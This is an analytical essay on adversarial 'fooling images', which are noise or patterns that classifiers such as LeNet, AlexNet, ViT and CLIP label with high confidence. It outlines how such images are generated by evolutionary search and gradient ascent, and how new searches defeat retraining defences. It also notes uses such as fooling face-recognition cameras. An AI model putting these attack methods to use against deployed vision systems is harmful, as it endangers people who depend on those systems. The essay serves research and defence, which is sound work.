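# Fooling images: a general weakness of neural networks, or a difference in how people and networks search a picture?

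## What fooling images are and what is in dispute

A fooling image is a picture that people find meaningless but that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, assigns to one category with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) introduced the term in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* and made fooling images for all ten handwritten digits. One of them is 28 pixels on each side and looks like grey static to a person, but a neural network built to read handwritten digits labels it a 4 with 99.99% confidence. The same network misread only 0.94% of ordinary handwritten digits.

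People draw two different lessons from the static 4. Some take it as proof that neural networks are brittle, and that good results on ordinary pictures hide a weakness that will show up elsewhere. Others doubt that the comparison with people is fair, because the network had to name a digit and may have based its answer on a small or faint part of the picture that a person would ignore. Deciding between these views requires knowing what the 99.99% measures.

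### How a classifier arrives at a label

The input to a classifier is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel for a colour picture. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes a result to the next layer. The last layer produces one score for each category, or class. The weights start out roughly random. During training, a program runs the network on a large collection of labelled pictures, the training set, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the correct label's score relative to the others. People label each picture as a whole, without describing what a 4, for example, looks like or marking the part of the picture that makes it a 4. Training therefore strengthens any feature that helps to tell the classes apart.

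Research on fooling images often uses two collections of pictures. MNIST has 60,000 small greyscale training images of handwritten digits, in ten classes. ImageNet, in the 2012 version that Nguyen and colleagues used, has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, including starfish, remote controls, school buses and many breeds of dog. ImageNet is much harder to classify, but in both collections every training picture is labelled with one of the collection's classes. A network trained only on MNIST has never received static, a letter or a blank page as input.

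The classifier must choose from a closed label set, which is a fixed list of classes with no "none of these" option. The digit reader has ten possible outputs, so it will label even a photograph of a shoe as a digit. A person can say that the photograph shows a shoe and that the static shows nothing.

A classifier's confidence in a class is the probability it assigns to that class, expressed as a percentage. The last layer produces a raw score for each class, which can be any number. A final step converts these scores into positive percentages that add up to 100, turning a moderate lead in score into a very large lead in percentage. Only the differences between the scores affect the result. A confidence of 99.99% for 4 therefore means that 4 scored far higher than the other nine digits, which share the remaining 0.01%. It does not measure how closely the picture resembles a 4, or whether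 the picture contains a digit at all.

The closed label set doesn't explain everything. The digit reader has to return some label for static, but it could spread its confidence evenly, at 10% per digit, which a sensible user would read as complete uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues mention low confidence across all classes as one of the results they might have got. Any explanation of fooling images therefore has to account for the confidence as well as the label.

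### Fooling images and perturbed images

The static 4 is an adversarial image, meaning an image made on purpose to cause a wrong label. The better-known adversarial images are perturbed images, which are ordinary images altered, often slightly, so that a classifier changes its label. In the standard example, which *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) reproduces, a classifier labels a photograph of a panda "gibbon" after a change that leaves the panda looking the same to people. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) makes the same distinction between fooling images and perturbed images. Its fooling images include a set of oriented lines labelled "baseball" and a patch of coloured static labelled "armadillo". Its perturbed images include a daisy labelled as a jaguar and a handwritten 6 labelled as a 5.

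Perturbed images and fooling images are made differently. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014) describes making a perturbed image by taking a given picture and looking for the smallest change that gives it the desired label. The criticism is that the network lacks continuity, since two pictures that look alike to a person get different labels. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* points out that Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, did not begin with correctly classified images. They could begin with random pixels and let a search change the picture in whatever way raised the score, without keeping it near a real photograph or digit. Nguyen and colleagues write that a perturbed image sits just across the border from a natural image of another class, while a fooling image can lie far from every picture in the training set.

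A finding about one kind does not automatically hold for the other. The correct label for a perturbed image of a panda, "panda", is on the ImageNet list and the network misses it, whereas no label on the MNIST list is correct for static. Adding a "none of these" option might help with static but not with the panda, for which that answer is also wrong. Conversely, a network could keep its label steady through every small change to a photograph and still confidently label static, because steadiness near photographs does not limit how the network responds to very different images.

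Perturbed images are also harder to explain by an overlooked part of the picture. A faint 4 in static would have no competitor, but the panda in the perturbed photograph is still large and plain, and a proponent would have to explain why a barely visible trace of gibbon outweighs it. The explanation suits some perturbed images better. Zhou and Firestone include photographs with noise in only one corner, where it is at least natural to suppose that a small region has a large effect.

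### The two accounts

On the general-weakness account, fooling images reveal a brittleness that also matters in ordinary use, because training rewards any cue that separates the classes in the training set, even if it has little to do with what makes something a 4 or a school bus. As long as new pictures resemble the training pictures, the cue and the object appear together and the labels are right. When one appears without the other, the network still labels the picture by the cue, and just as confidently. This failure is obvious with static, which no person could take for a digit, but it might also occur with a photograph, where it would be much harder to notice.

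Accuracy tests would give little warning of this. People and networks agree on new pictures of the classes in the training set, and *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision* adds that they still agree when the pictures are covered with large amounts of random noise. In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, Davis (2024) calls the good performance a "façade" and raises the possibility that neural networks are the wrong idea for computer vision. In Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room*, the researcher Amir Rosenfeld says that new work shows "how brittle current object detection systems are". Davis is discussing perturbed images, which look ordinary to people, and Rosenfeld is discussing systems that locate objects in a scene, so neither remark is about static. The general-weakness account treats all of these as signs of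 one weakness, which may be right but needs its own evidence.

If this view is right, it matters for both security and science. Zhou and Firestone mention an attacker who changes how a self-driving car reads a street sign. Nguyen and colleagues imagine someone getting past a face-recognition camera with a pattern of white noise, which bystanders might not recognise as an attempt to cheat. Many researchers also use these networks as models of human vision, and *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* presents the networks' confident labels as a sign that people and current networks classify images in fundamentally different ways. In that case, the networks would be poor models of human vision.

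According to the small-region account, the network responds to a small part of the image that resembles the class, while people judge the whole. Zhou and Firestone remark that some of the static images, on very close inspection, seem to contain a small "object", often near the centre. A person sees a frame full of noise, calls it noise and stops looking. The network has no "noise" label, and every picture in its training had a class to match, so ignoring whatever did not help to identify the class worked well. Its output then depends on whichever patch looks most like a digit, even if that patch fills little of the frame.

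If so, the static 4 is weaker evidence against the network than it looks. The 99.99% would mean something like "if this is any digit, it is a 4", which could be reasonable. Under the hidden-digit reading, the network's task is to answer "a digit is hidden here; which one is it?" Someone who holds the small-region account can agree that people and networks respond differently to static, but would deny that this shows a defect, since the person and the network were doing different tasks.

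This account does not easily explain the network's near certainty. A person who made out a 4 in a field of static would probably say "maybe a 4", and it is not obvious why a faint trace should produce a stronger response in a network. The general-weakness account has a different gap, because people's failure to see a 4 at a glance does not establish that none is there. The way people make fooling images does not settle the matter either, because the search that produces them keeps whatever raises the network's score, whether that is a recognisable pen stroke or a pattern that exploits a meaningless quirk of the weights.

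### Four questions that can be tested separately

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several questions as one. The most basic is whether the image contains anything that resembles the class. Simply looking is a poor test, because a person who already knows that the answer is 4 will tend to find a 4, much as people find faces in clouds. A fair test needs a control, such as static that the network labels differently. The answer may vary from image to image. Slate's *Artificial Intelligence Can't Recognize These Simple Images* (2015) notes that alternating yellow and black bands can pass for a school bus if one squints, whereas the pictures of pure static look like nothing at all.

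People and networks usually answer different questions about a fooling image. A person asked "What is this?" can give any answer, including "noise", while the network can only choose from a list of labels. A forced-choice test, in which people must also pick one of the labels offered, makes the two tasks more alike and helps test whether people can see the resemblance too. Google DeepMind (2024) describes a similar test with perturbed images, in which people saw two versions of a picture, neither of which looked anything like a cat, and had to say which was more cat-like. Guessing would split the choices evenly over many trials, so a steady departure from 50% would show that the alteration had some effect on people. If the same kind of test were run with static, a good score would show that the picture holds a clue people can use, but not that the network used the same clue. A poor score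 would leave open the possibility that the clue is too faint, or too thinly spread over the pixels, for the human eye.

A separate matter is whether networks use such evidence on normal images. A fooling image reveals one input that produces a high score, which is less than it may seem. *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* explains how to work out, from the weights alone, the image that most strongly activates a given unit of a network. That image is the strongest trigger among all possible grids of pixels, and a real handwritten 4 might contain hardly any of it. To learn what the network relies on when it reads real digits, one has to study real digits, for instance by covering one region at a time and recording how much the score changes. Researchers often call this the network's attention to a region: how much that region affects the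 answer. (The "attention" component of the networks known as transformers is something else.)

The most important practical question is whether the causes of fooling images also produce errors in ordinary use. Ordinary errors alone would not show this, because networks also mislabel photographs due to blur, bad lighting or mistakes in the training labels, which have no clear connection with static. Evidence for the general-weakness account would be cases in which nobody tampered with the picture but the wrong label had the same cause as in fooling images, such as a confident answer based on one small patch. Deliberate attacks are a separate concern, because a pattern that opens a locked door is a security problem even if nothing like it ever occurs by accident.

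Both accounts can be partly true. If the static does contain a faint 4, and people pick it out when they have to choose a digit, then the small-region account is right about that picture. But the network might rely on equally small patches in everyday photographs and mislabel a street scene because of a small piece of striped cloth, as the general-weakness account predicts. The explanation could also vary between pictures. The network's label for the yellow and black stripes might reflect a real resemblance, while its labels for some of the static might be little more than an accident of the weights.

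## The experiments that produced the first fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues made fooling images while trying to make recognisable ones. On the website PicBreeder, visitors pick the computer-generated pictures they like, and a program makes altered copies of them for the next round. Over many rounds, people had bred pictures they could name, and when Nguyen and colleagues ran some of these through an ImageNet network, its top label was often related to the name. This gave them some reason to hope that pictures that scored well with a network would look right to people too. Their own study, released in December 2014 and presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2015, replaced the human visitors with a network.

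The experiments used a small network called LeNet to read digits and AlexNet, then a widely known network, to classify photographs. AlexNet's first choice was wrong for 42.6% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs.

### A search that keeps one champion per class

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the ones that score best. Here the candidates are images and the score is the network's confidence. The search runs as follows:

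1. The program creates a starting population of random images.
2. It picks one image from the population at random and makes a copy with random changes, called mutations.
3. The network classifies the copy, which gives a confidence for every class on the list.
4. For each class, the program compares this confidence with the highest that any earlier image has reached. If the copy scores higher, it becomes the new champion for that class.

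The program then repeats from the second step thousands of times. If the current champion for 4 has a confidence of 62%, a mutated copy replaces it at 63% but not at 61%. The same copy could also become the champion for 9 if it beat the current 9, so a line of images can start in one class and end up in another. This version of the algorithm, MAP-Elites, let the researchers evolve images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes at once. They report that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results more slowly.

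The program has no real digits to compare with, and it needs no access to the network's weights, only to its output.

### Static, patterns and gradient ascent

The kind of picture the program produces depends on how it stores and changes images. A directly encoded image is a list of pixel values, with 784 numbers for a digit-sized picture and almost 200,000 for an ImageNet picture, which has three numbers per pixel. Each number starts at a random value between 0 and 255. At first it has a 10% chance of changing in any mutation, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations, or rounds of mutated copies. Because each number changes independently of its neighbours, the picture looks like static from start to finish.

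An indirectly encoded image is the output of a formula that takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness or colour. The program mutates the formula instead of the pixels, so one mutation can change the whole picture. The formula is a small network of simple mathematical functions. A sine function produces repeating stripes, and a bell curve makes the left half of the picture mirror the right. The search starts with very simple formulas and adds functions over time. PicBreeder uses the same kind of formula, so Nguyen and colleagues knew that it could produce pictures people recognise.

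Their third method uses gradient ascent instead of evolution. A program uses the network's weights to calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the network's confidence in a chosen class. It then adjusts every pixel slightly in that direction and repeats the process. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of the ImageNet pictures plus a little random noise, and stopped when the confidence reached 99.99%.

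### How confident the networks were

For each of the ten digits, every run of the search took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that LeNet classified as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. The indirect encoding reached the same confidence in only a few generations. Its pictures had strokes and other regular shapes but did not look like digits to the researchers.

The images shared features with real digits, even though the runs began from different random formulas. Across 50 independent runs, the images for 1 tended to have vertical bars, and the images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for 3 and 8 often resembled each other, which the researchers connect with the fact that a 3 and its mirror image together make an 8. These results can support both accounts of fooling images. They fit the small-region account because a vertical bar makes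 up most of a 1. They also fit the general-weakness account, because a network that is 99.99% confident in a 2 based on the bar at its base has treated part of the digit as the whole.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because its training set was small, so they turned to AlexNet and the far larger ImageNet collection. They averaged AlexNet's confidence over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each image, so a pattern could not depend on one exact alignment. Static now did much worse, with a median confidence of 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 generations. That is still about 200 times the 0.1% that each class would receive if AlexNet spread its confidence evenly. For 45 classes, the search found static that AlexNet classified with at least 99% confidence.

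The indirect encoding reached a median confidence of 88.11% after only 5,000 generations, and many of its images passed 99.99%. For comparison, the researchers ran AlexNet on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives a median confidence of 60.3% for all the photographs, 86.7% for those AlexNet classified correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A typical indirectly encoded image therefore received about as much confidence as a correctly classified photograph. A confidence threshold high enough to filter out the fooling images would also have rejected many correct answers.

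The search was less successful with dogs and cats. ImageNet has many separate classes for their breeds, and the images found for these classes had low confidence scores. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations. AlexNet was trained on far more images of dogs and cats than of other categories, so it may have learned them more thoroughly. Alternatively, an image that looks somewhat like a Japanese spaniel also looks somewhat like a Blenheim spaniel, and because the scores must add up to 100%, a higher score for one breed leaves less for the other. This second explanation doesn't depend on how well the network learned the breeds, and it means that the near certainty for other classes may come partly from the list of classes, which includes nothing very similar to "school bus" or "starfish".

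Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% confidence, with pictures that were mostly unrecognisable. When the researchers blurred the picture slightly at each step and pulled its pixel values back towards the average, more recognisable features appeared, though confidence fell somewhat. With only the pull towards the average, the mean confidence was still 98.6%. With the strongest blurring, confidence never reached 99% for many classes, but some of the pictures were clearer. So the same network gives high scores to both meaningless and partly recognisable pictures, and the search method helps determine which kind it produces.

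### Follow-up tests

Many of the indirectly encoded images repeat one element, such as the buttons on a remote control. The formula that generates the images tends to produce repetition anyway, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand to test whether repetition also raised the network's confidence. In many images, confidence fell slightly. They conclude that networks tend to learn an object's small and medium-sized features rather than its overall structure, since dozens of repeated parts should make a picture look less like the object.

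The result only partly fits the small-region account. The network kept most of its confidence with only the remaining copies, which fits the idea that a small part of the picture can be enough to produce the label. But the extra copies raised its confidence further, which suggests that the network adds up evidence from all over the picture rather than relying on one convincing patch. The researchers did not run this test on static, which has no separate elements to remove.

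The researchers also tested whether the images depended on one network's particular weights. They trained pairs of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights, evolved indirectly encoded images on one, and gave them to the other. The second network chose the same label for 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the MNIST images, compared with about 0.1% and 10% for random guessing. Both networks gave the same label with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images. More than nine in ten of the images with matching labels received a higher confidence score from the network they were evolved on.

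Transfer was weaker between networks of different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a more accurate network with a 31.3% error rate, to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet. GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's label for 17.3% of the images evolved on AlexNet. These rates are far above chance, so the patterns cannot all be accidents of a single set of weights, but much of the confidence is still specific to one network. Transfer also does not show that the shared pattern is a real resemblance, because all of these networks learned from the same photographs and may have picked up the same misleading cue. The test covered only indirectly encoded images, so it does not show whether static transfers.

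On a page published by NVIDIA, the researchers recount that a colleague, Dileep George, pointed an image-recognition phone app at a laptop displaying their images, and the app was fooled. A phone camera changes the scale, angle and lighting, which should destroy any pattern that depends on exact pixel values, so the result suggests that the images did not rely on such patterns. But the trial was informal, with no count of successes and failures.

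If different networks make partly different mistakes, averaging their answers might prevent fooling. Nguyen and colleagues evolved images to maximize the average confidence of three networks with different designs. After 4,000 generations, the median confidence was 65.2%, lower than for AlexNet alone, but for 231 of the 1,000 classes the average confidence was at least 90%. An image can reach that average only if each network gives it at least 70%.

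In the last follow-up, the researchers gave the network a way to reject fooling images. They added a new class, "fooling images", filled it with images from earlier searches, trained a new network on the enlarged training set and ran the search again. For digits, they repeated this until they had fifteen networks, adding the newly evolved images each time. This did not make the networks reliably reject new fooling images. The median confidence of the new images went up and down, with a low of 72.52% for the fourth network, but it was 99.15% for the fifteenth, when fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. All fifteen networks still had an error rate of about 1% or less on ordinary digits.

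The same remedy had a large effect on ImageNet. The researchers added 9,000 fooling images to the training set, about seven times as many images as in an ordinary class, and the network's median confidence in newly evolved images dropped from 88.1% to 11.7%. The retrained network was as accurate as before on ordinary photographs. Retraining with a smaller share of fooling images did not prevent fooling.

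To find out what the retrained network had learned to reject, the researchers tested it on 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, none of which had been in its training set. It put 45 of them in the "fooling images" class. A "none of these" class can evidently help, but here it helped because the network had learned to detect the style of pictures drawn by this kind of formula, including pictures in which people can see an object. This suggests why retraining failed for digits, since, as the researchers note, a formula's smooth strokes are harder to tell from a handwritten digit than from a photograph. The experiment did not check whether the network would also reject static.

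### Concessions, and what the design leaves out

Nguyen and colleagues call the images "unrecognizable" in their title, but they qualify this in several places. They write that the indirectly encoded images often contain some features of the class. The image for "starfish" has the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Once people know the label, they can often see why the network assigned it. Some of the images do resemble their class, including those for chain-link fence, bagel, strawberry and monarch butterfly. The researchers allow that even in some of the static images, a person who knows the label might make out features of the class.

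They explain these features by saying that the search needs only what sets one class apart from the others. An image must have buttons to score higher as a remote control than as any of the other 999 classes, but it doesn't need a casing or edges. They attribute the confidence to such networks learning to divide images among classes without learning which images are likely to occur.

These concessions matter because "unrecognisable" was the researchers' own judgement. They ran no test in which people looked at the images and said what they saw, and they never asked anyone to choose among the network's labels. Their claim that an unprompted person would not name the class is plausible for most of the published pictures. It does not show that people could not pick the right label from a list. (The images did reach one outside audience. The researchers entered a selection in a juried student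 art exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of submissions, and won an award.)

The experiments also provide no information about errors in ordinary use. The ImageNet comparison used ordinary photographs only as a baseline for confidence, and nobody examined whether AlexNet's mistakes on them had anything in common with the fooling images. A long search selected each fooling image from thousands of candidates. Such a search can show that confident mistakes exist and that a program can find them without much trouble, but not how often a camera would produce one.

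### Repetitions on later networks

Fooling images also work on networks newer than AlexNet, including some with defences against perturbed images. In adversarial training, the best-known of these defences, the training program keeps perturbing the training images and teaches the network to label them correctly anyway. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) describes gradient ascent from random noise on networks trained this way. The search found pictures that the networks assigned to each of the ten digits with 100% confidence, and it did the same for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) likewise reports that unrecognisable images with high-confidence digit labels are easy to find for a leading defended network. In the pictures from one of the defended digit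 networks, however, a 3, a 4 and a 7 are almost legible, which gives some support to the small-region account.

*SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) is the most direct repetition. The researchers ran both evolutionary searches again on AlexNet and on two later networks. ResNet-50 is a much deeper network of the same general type as AlexNet, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square patches and relates them to one another. The researchers first used the original study's settings, which come to about 2,000 tries per class for indirectly encoded images and 8,000 for static. They then ran a longer search with 50,000 tries per class for both. The table gives the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its last column shows the results for their own new method.

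| Network | Indirect, 2,000 tries | Direct, 8,000 tries | Indirect, 50,000 tries | Direct, 50,000 tries | New method, 50,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 25.89% | 99.15% | 99.91% | 96.85% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 28.67% | 81.82% | 79.51% | 98.02% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 95.08% | 92.41% | 99.49% | 99.61% |

The AlexNet figures for the original settings are close to those from 2014, so the first result holds up. Static had seemed to work for only a minority of ImageNet classes, but with a longer search its median on AlexNet rises to 99.91%. The low figure in the original study appears to have come mainly from stopping the search early, rather than from any protection given by a large and varied training set.

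Newer networks were not consistently harder to fool. ResNet-50 was the hardest of the three to fool with either evolutionary search, but ViT-B/16, the most recent design, gave static a median confidence of 95.08% even with the original number of tries. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, and Gupta and colleagues' description of ViT-B/16 as "arguably the current state-of-the-art classifier" is generous for a design more than five years old. Still, the effect is clearly not limited to AlexNet.

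Their new method, SPOOF, is simpler than evolving images. It starts with a black picture, picks one pixel and one colour channel at random, gives it a random value, and keeps the change only if the confidence in the chosen class goes up. The finished pictures differ from plain black in fewer than 4% of their pixels. The mean confidence was 75.42% for AlexNet and 79.53% for ResNet-50, lower than the medians in the table, because a fair number of classes stayed well below certainty. For ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%.

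A nearly black picture is hard for the small-region account to explain, because it contains so little that could resemble a dog or a quilt. It does not rule the account out, though, because a few hundred dots can form an outline. Gupta and colleagues, like Nguyen and colleagues before them, also judged the pictures unrecognisable without testing this on people.

They also repeated the retraining and concluded that it offers "no meaningful resilience", a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They retrained only the final layer of each network and froze the rest, so the network could reweigh the features it already had but could not learn new ones. Nguyen and colleagues had trained a whole new network. This difference may well explain why the median for indirectly encoded images on AlexNet fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, compared with a fall to 11.7% in the original study. Even the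 limited retraining had one striking success, cutting the median for static on ResNet-50 from 79.51% to 2.60%, though it did nothing against static on ViT-B/16. SPOOF recovered medians above 97% on all three retrained networks, but with three times as many tries.

Vision-language models, which connect pictures with text, provide a different test because they need no fixed list of classes. One of the most widely used, OpenAI's CLIP, converts a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers and measures how closely the lists align. A perfect match would score 1, but in practice a well-fitting caption scores about 0.3. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) searched for a single picture that would fit many captions at once. For the titles of ten famous paintings, gradient ascent produced an unrecognisable picture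 that scored about 0.54 with every title, while the paintings themselves scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own. An evolutionary search without access to the model's weights did less well, but its picture still matched or narrowly beat the real paintings' scores.

CLIP scores each caption independently, so the high scores cannot be a by-product of percentages that must add up to 100. Plain random noise scored only 0.12 to 0.18 with the ten titles, about as much as a painting with the wrong title, so the search had to find something that ordinary noise lacks. Freiberger and colleagues found the relevant information spread over the whole picture, and covering or cropping the picture weakened its effect. That counts against a hidden patch in this case, although a picture made to fit ten captions at once may differ from one made to fit a single label. Shifting CLIP's picture codes and caption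 codes closer together was an effective defence against the existing pictures. For 25 ImageNet classes, the share of real photographs that the gradient-ascent picture outscored fell from 99.92% to 3.2%, but a new search against the altered model raised it to 63.2%.

A more recent experiment with CLIP bears on why the pictures look meaningless. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, confirmed that plain gradient ascent on the pixels gives noise-like patterns. They then built the picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together while randomly shifting the picture and adding noise. This produced coherent scenes, such as a volcanic eruption with a plume above a landscape, with no further training of the model. The result extends what Nguyen and colleagues saw when they blurred their pictures. It also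 weakens their inference that networks learn parts and not overall structure, at least for CLIP, since the model's score could guide a search to a whole scene. But it does not rule out a weakness in the model, because CLIP also gives the noise-like patterns high scores.

No one appears to have run the 2014 search against the conversational vision-language models of 2025 and 2026. These models answer questions about pictures in free text, so they could in principle answer "this is static", which LeNet and AlexNet could not, and it is unclear whether a search could make them name an object instead. The nearest work concerns other failures. *FoCLIP* (2025) uses "fooling image" for pictures that raise CLIP's score while keeping their visual quality, so they are not meaningless to people. *Mirage Probes* (2026) discusses the finding that vision-language models give confident and often correct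 answers to questions about a picture even when they are given no picture.

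## Why a classifier can be certain about noise

LeNet's 99.99% confidence that the static was a 4 depends on the formula that turns raw scores into percentages and on how far apart those scores can get on pictures unlike any in the training set.

### The arithmetic of 99.99%

The formula is called softmax. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each class's score, then divides the result for one class by the total for all classes:

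confidence in class k = e^(score of k) ÷ [e^(score of class 1) + e^(score of class 2) + … + e^(score of the last class)]

Suppose a classifier gives nine of the ten digits the same score and gives 4 a score L points higher. Its confidence in 4 is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9e^(−L)). A lead of 2 gives 45%, a lead of 5 gives 94%, and a lead of about 11.4 gives 99.99%. With 1,000 classes, the 9 in the formula becomes 999, and 99.99% confidence requires a lead of about 16.1. Having a hundred times as many classes raises the required lead by less than 5 points because each additional point multiplies the leading class's odds by about 2.7.

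The network's confidence depends only on how far the top score is above the others. It is 99.99% if 4 scores 11.4 and the other digits score 0, and also if 4 scores −88.6 and the others score −100. Even if raw scores measured resemblance, a picture with the second set of scores would not resemble any digit, and the network would choose 4 only as the least bad match.

### Class regions that are mostly empty

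Nguyen and colleagues explain their results mainly by the difference between discriminative and generative models. A discriminative model, such as LeNet or AlexNet, learns p(class | image), the probability of each class given the picture. A generative model also learns p(image), how likely the picture is to occur at all. Discriminative training only has to place borders between the classes. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the region on one side of a border can therefore be much larger than the area the training pictures occupy, and that a picture deep inside this region can get high confidence despite being far from every real example.

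*Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (Roos, 2020) illustrates this with pictures only three pixels wide, so that every possible picture is a point in a cube. Each training picture contained a two-pixel "ramp" that got either brighter or darker from left to right. After ordinary training, the classifier assigned every point in the cube to one of these two classes, although real ramps occupy only small parts of it. The space of digit pictures is far emptier. With 784 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, there are more than 10^1888 possible pictures, and MNIST has 60,000 for training.

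Training does little to shape a network's response to pictures unlike the ones it was trained on. *Intuiting Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks via a Simple Computational Experiment* suggests that training changes the random starting weights only as much as the training pictures require, so the response to very different pictures may stay close to what it was before training.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that a generative model could discount its confidence when p(image) is low. The discount would have to be a separate step from calculating that confidence. In a made-up example where all ten digits are equally common, a generative model gives some static a probability of 10^−500 if the digit is 4 and 10^−505 for each other digit. Its confidence in 4 is then 1 ÷ (1 + 9 × 10^−5), or 99.99%. This calculation is correct because the model's labels don't include "no digit". Only the tiny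 p(image) would indicate that the picture is nothing like the training data.

### Why the scores drift apart

When a picture has many pixels, small effects from each can add up to a large lead for one class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) starts with a linear classifier, whose score for each class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If a picture has n pixels with weights of average size m, shifting every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the score adds ε × m × n. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* gives an example with ten input numbers and weights of 1 or −1. Shifting each number by 0.5 in the right direction raises the score from −3 to 2, and the probability of the class from 5% to 88%. With 784 pixels and weights of average size, say, 0.1, a shift of 0.15 per pixel would add almost 12 points, enough for a probability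 of 99.99% if the scores had started equal.

Deep networks are not linear overall, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. Their explanation mainly concerns perturbed images, where it is disputed. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* reports that linear behaviour alone is not enough to cause adversarial examples.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more precise result for ReLU networks, a common family. Each unit in a ReLU network passes on a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of straight-sided regions. Within each region, every class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

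Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by a growing factor α moves it outward along a straight line. There are finitely many regions, and a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it, so beyond some value of α the line stays in a single region. From there, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows. One class normally has the highest rate, so its lead over every other class grows without limit and its softmax confidence approaches 100%.

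The theorem is that for almost any starting picture, and any confidence below 100%, there is some α at which the network reaches that confidence in some class. The exceptions are the rare starting pictures for which two classes tie for the highest rate. The theorem also requires that no two classes have identical pixel weights within a region, since two such classes could stay tied however far the picture moved. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

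As the researchers note, the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixels have a maximum brightness and a real picture can't move outward forever. To test the effect in practice, they multiplied random noise by α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of these inputs were no longer valid pictures. But in a similar test that forced the pixel values back into the permitted range, each of four ordinarily trained networks still classified at least 98.7% of the pictures with more than 95% confidence. This clipping turns many pixels pure white, so the pictures aren't typical noise.

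A network's confidence about unoptimised noise depends a good deal on the kind of noise. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit network 10,000 samples in which each pixel value came from a bell curve centred on 0, and counted any confidence above 50% as an error. The error rate was 98.35%, and the average confidence on the errors was 92.8%. About two-thirds of the values in these samples fall outside the normal pixel range of 0 to 1, so the inputs are already far away in the theorem's sense. Hein and colleagues kept their noise within the valid range and blurred it, and their MNIST network had an average top confidence of only 46.3%. When they searched for small changes to the same noise that would raise the confidence, the average reached 100%.

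Goodfellow and colleagues also found that the digit network labelled 45.3% of its false alarms as 5s and none as 8s. It's hard to see why random noise would contain so many faint 5s and no faint 8s, so the pattern looks more like a bias in the network. That counts against the small-region account for this kind of noise. It applies less to static produced by a long search, because the search could have picked up real features of a digit.

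The theorem does not cover vision transformers, because they use smoother units and rescale their internal values as they go. Yet one of them, ViT-B/16, was the easiest of the three networks to fool with static in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. Growth in the scores of ReLU networks is therefore evidently not the only cause of high confidence.

### Is this just what classifiers do?

Some researchers said the 2014 images should have surprised no one. In KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning’s Deep Flaws)’s Deep Flaws*, Zachary Lipton writes that the result is "what we should expect". Recognisable pictures are a tiny part of all possible pictures, and for any linear classifier there are points far from both the border between classes and all the data. He adds that a jumble of words can similarly fool a program that sorts documents by topic.

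*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* supports this with an experiment on a linear classifier trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The classifier was only about 3% accurate, and adding some of its goldfish weights to a photograph or to random noise was enough to make it label the image a goldfish. One version gave 100% confidence to wrong classes. Goodfellow and colleagues likewise found that a simple linear digit classifier made errors on 59.8% of their noise samples, which is fewer than the deep network made but far too many to blame depth for the problem.

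I think this argument succeeds against the claim that deep learning introduced the fault. It does much less to defend the networks, because a predictable fault is still a fault if someone relies on the confidence score. Neither writer really denies this. Lipton says that wider interest in robust algorithms could benefit the whole field. *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* says that nothing in ordinary training forces probabilities to spread out on inputs far from the data, and that a fix will probably require different objectives or models.

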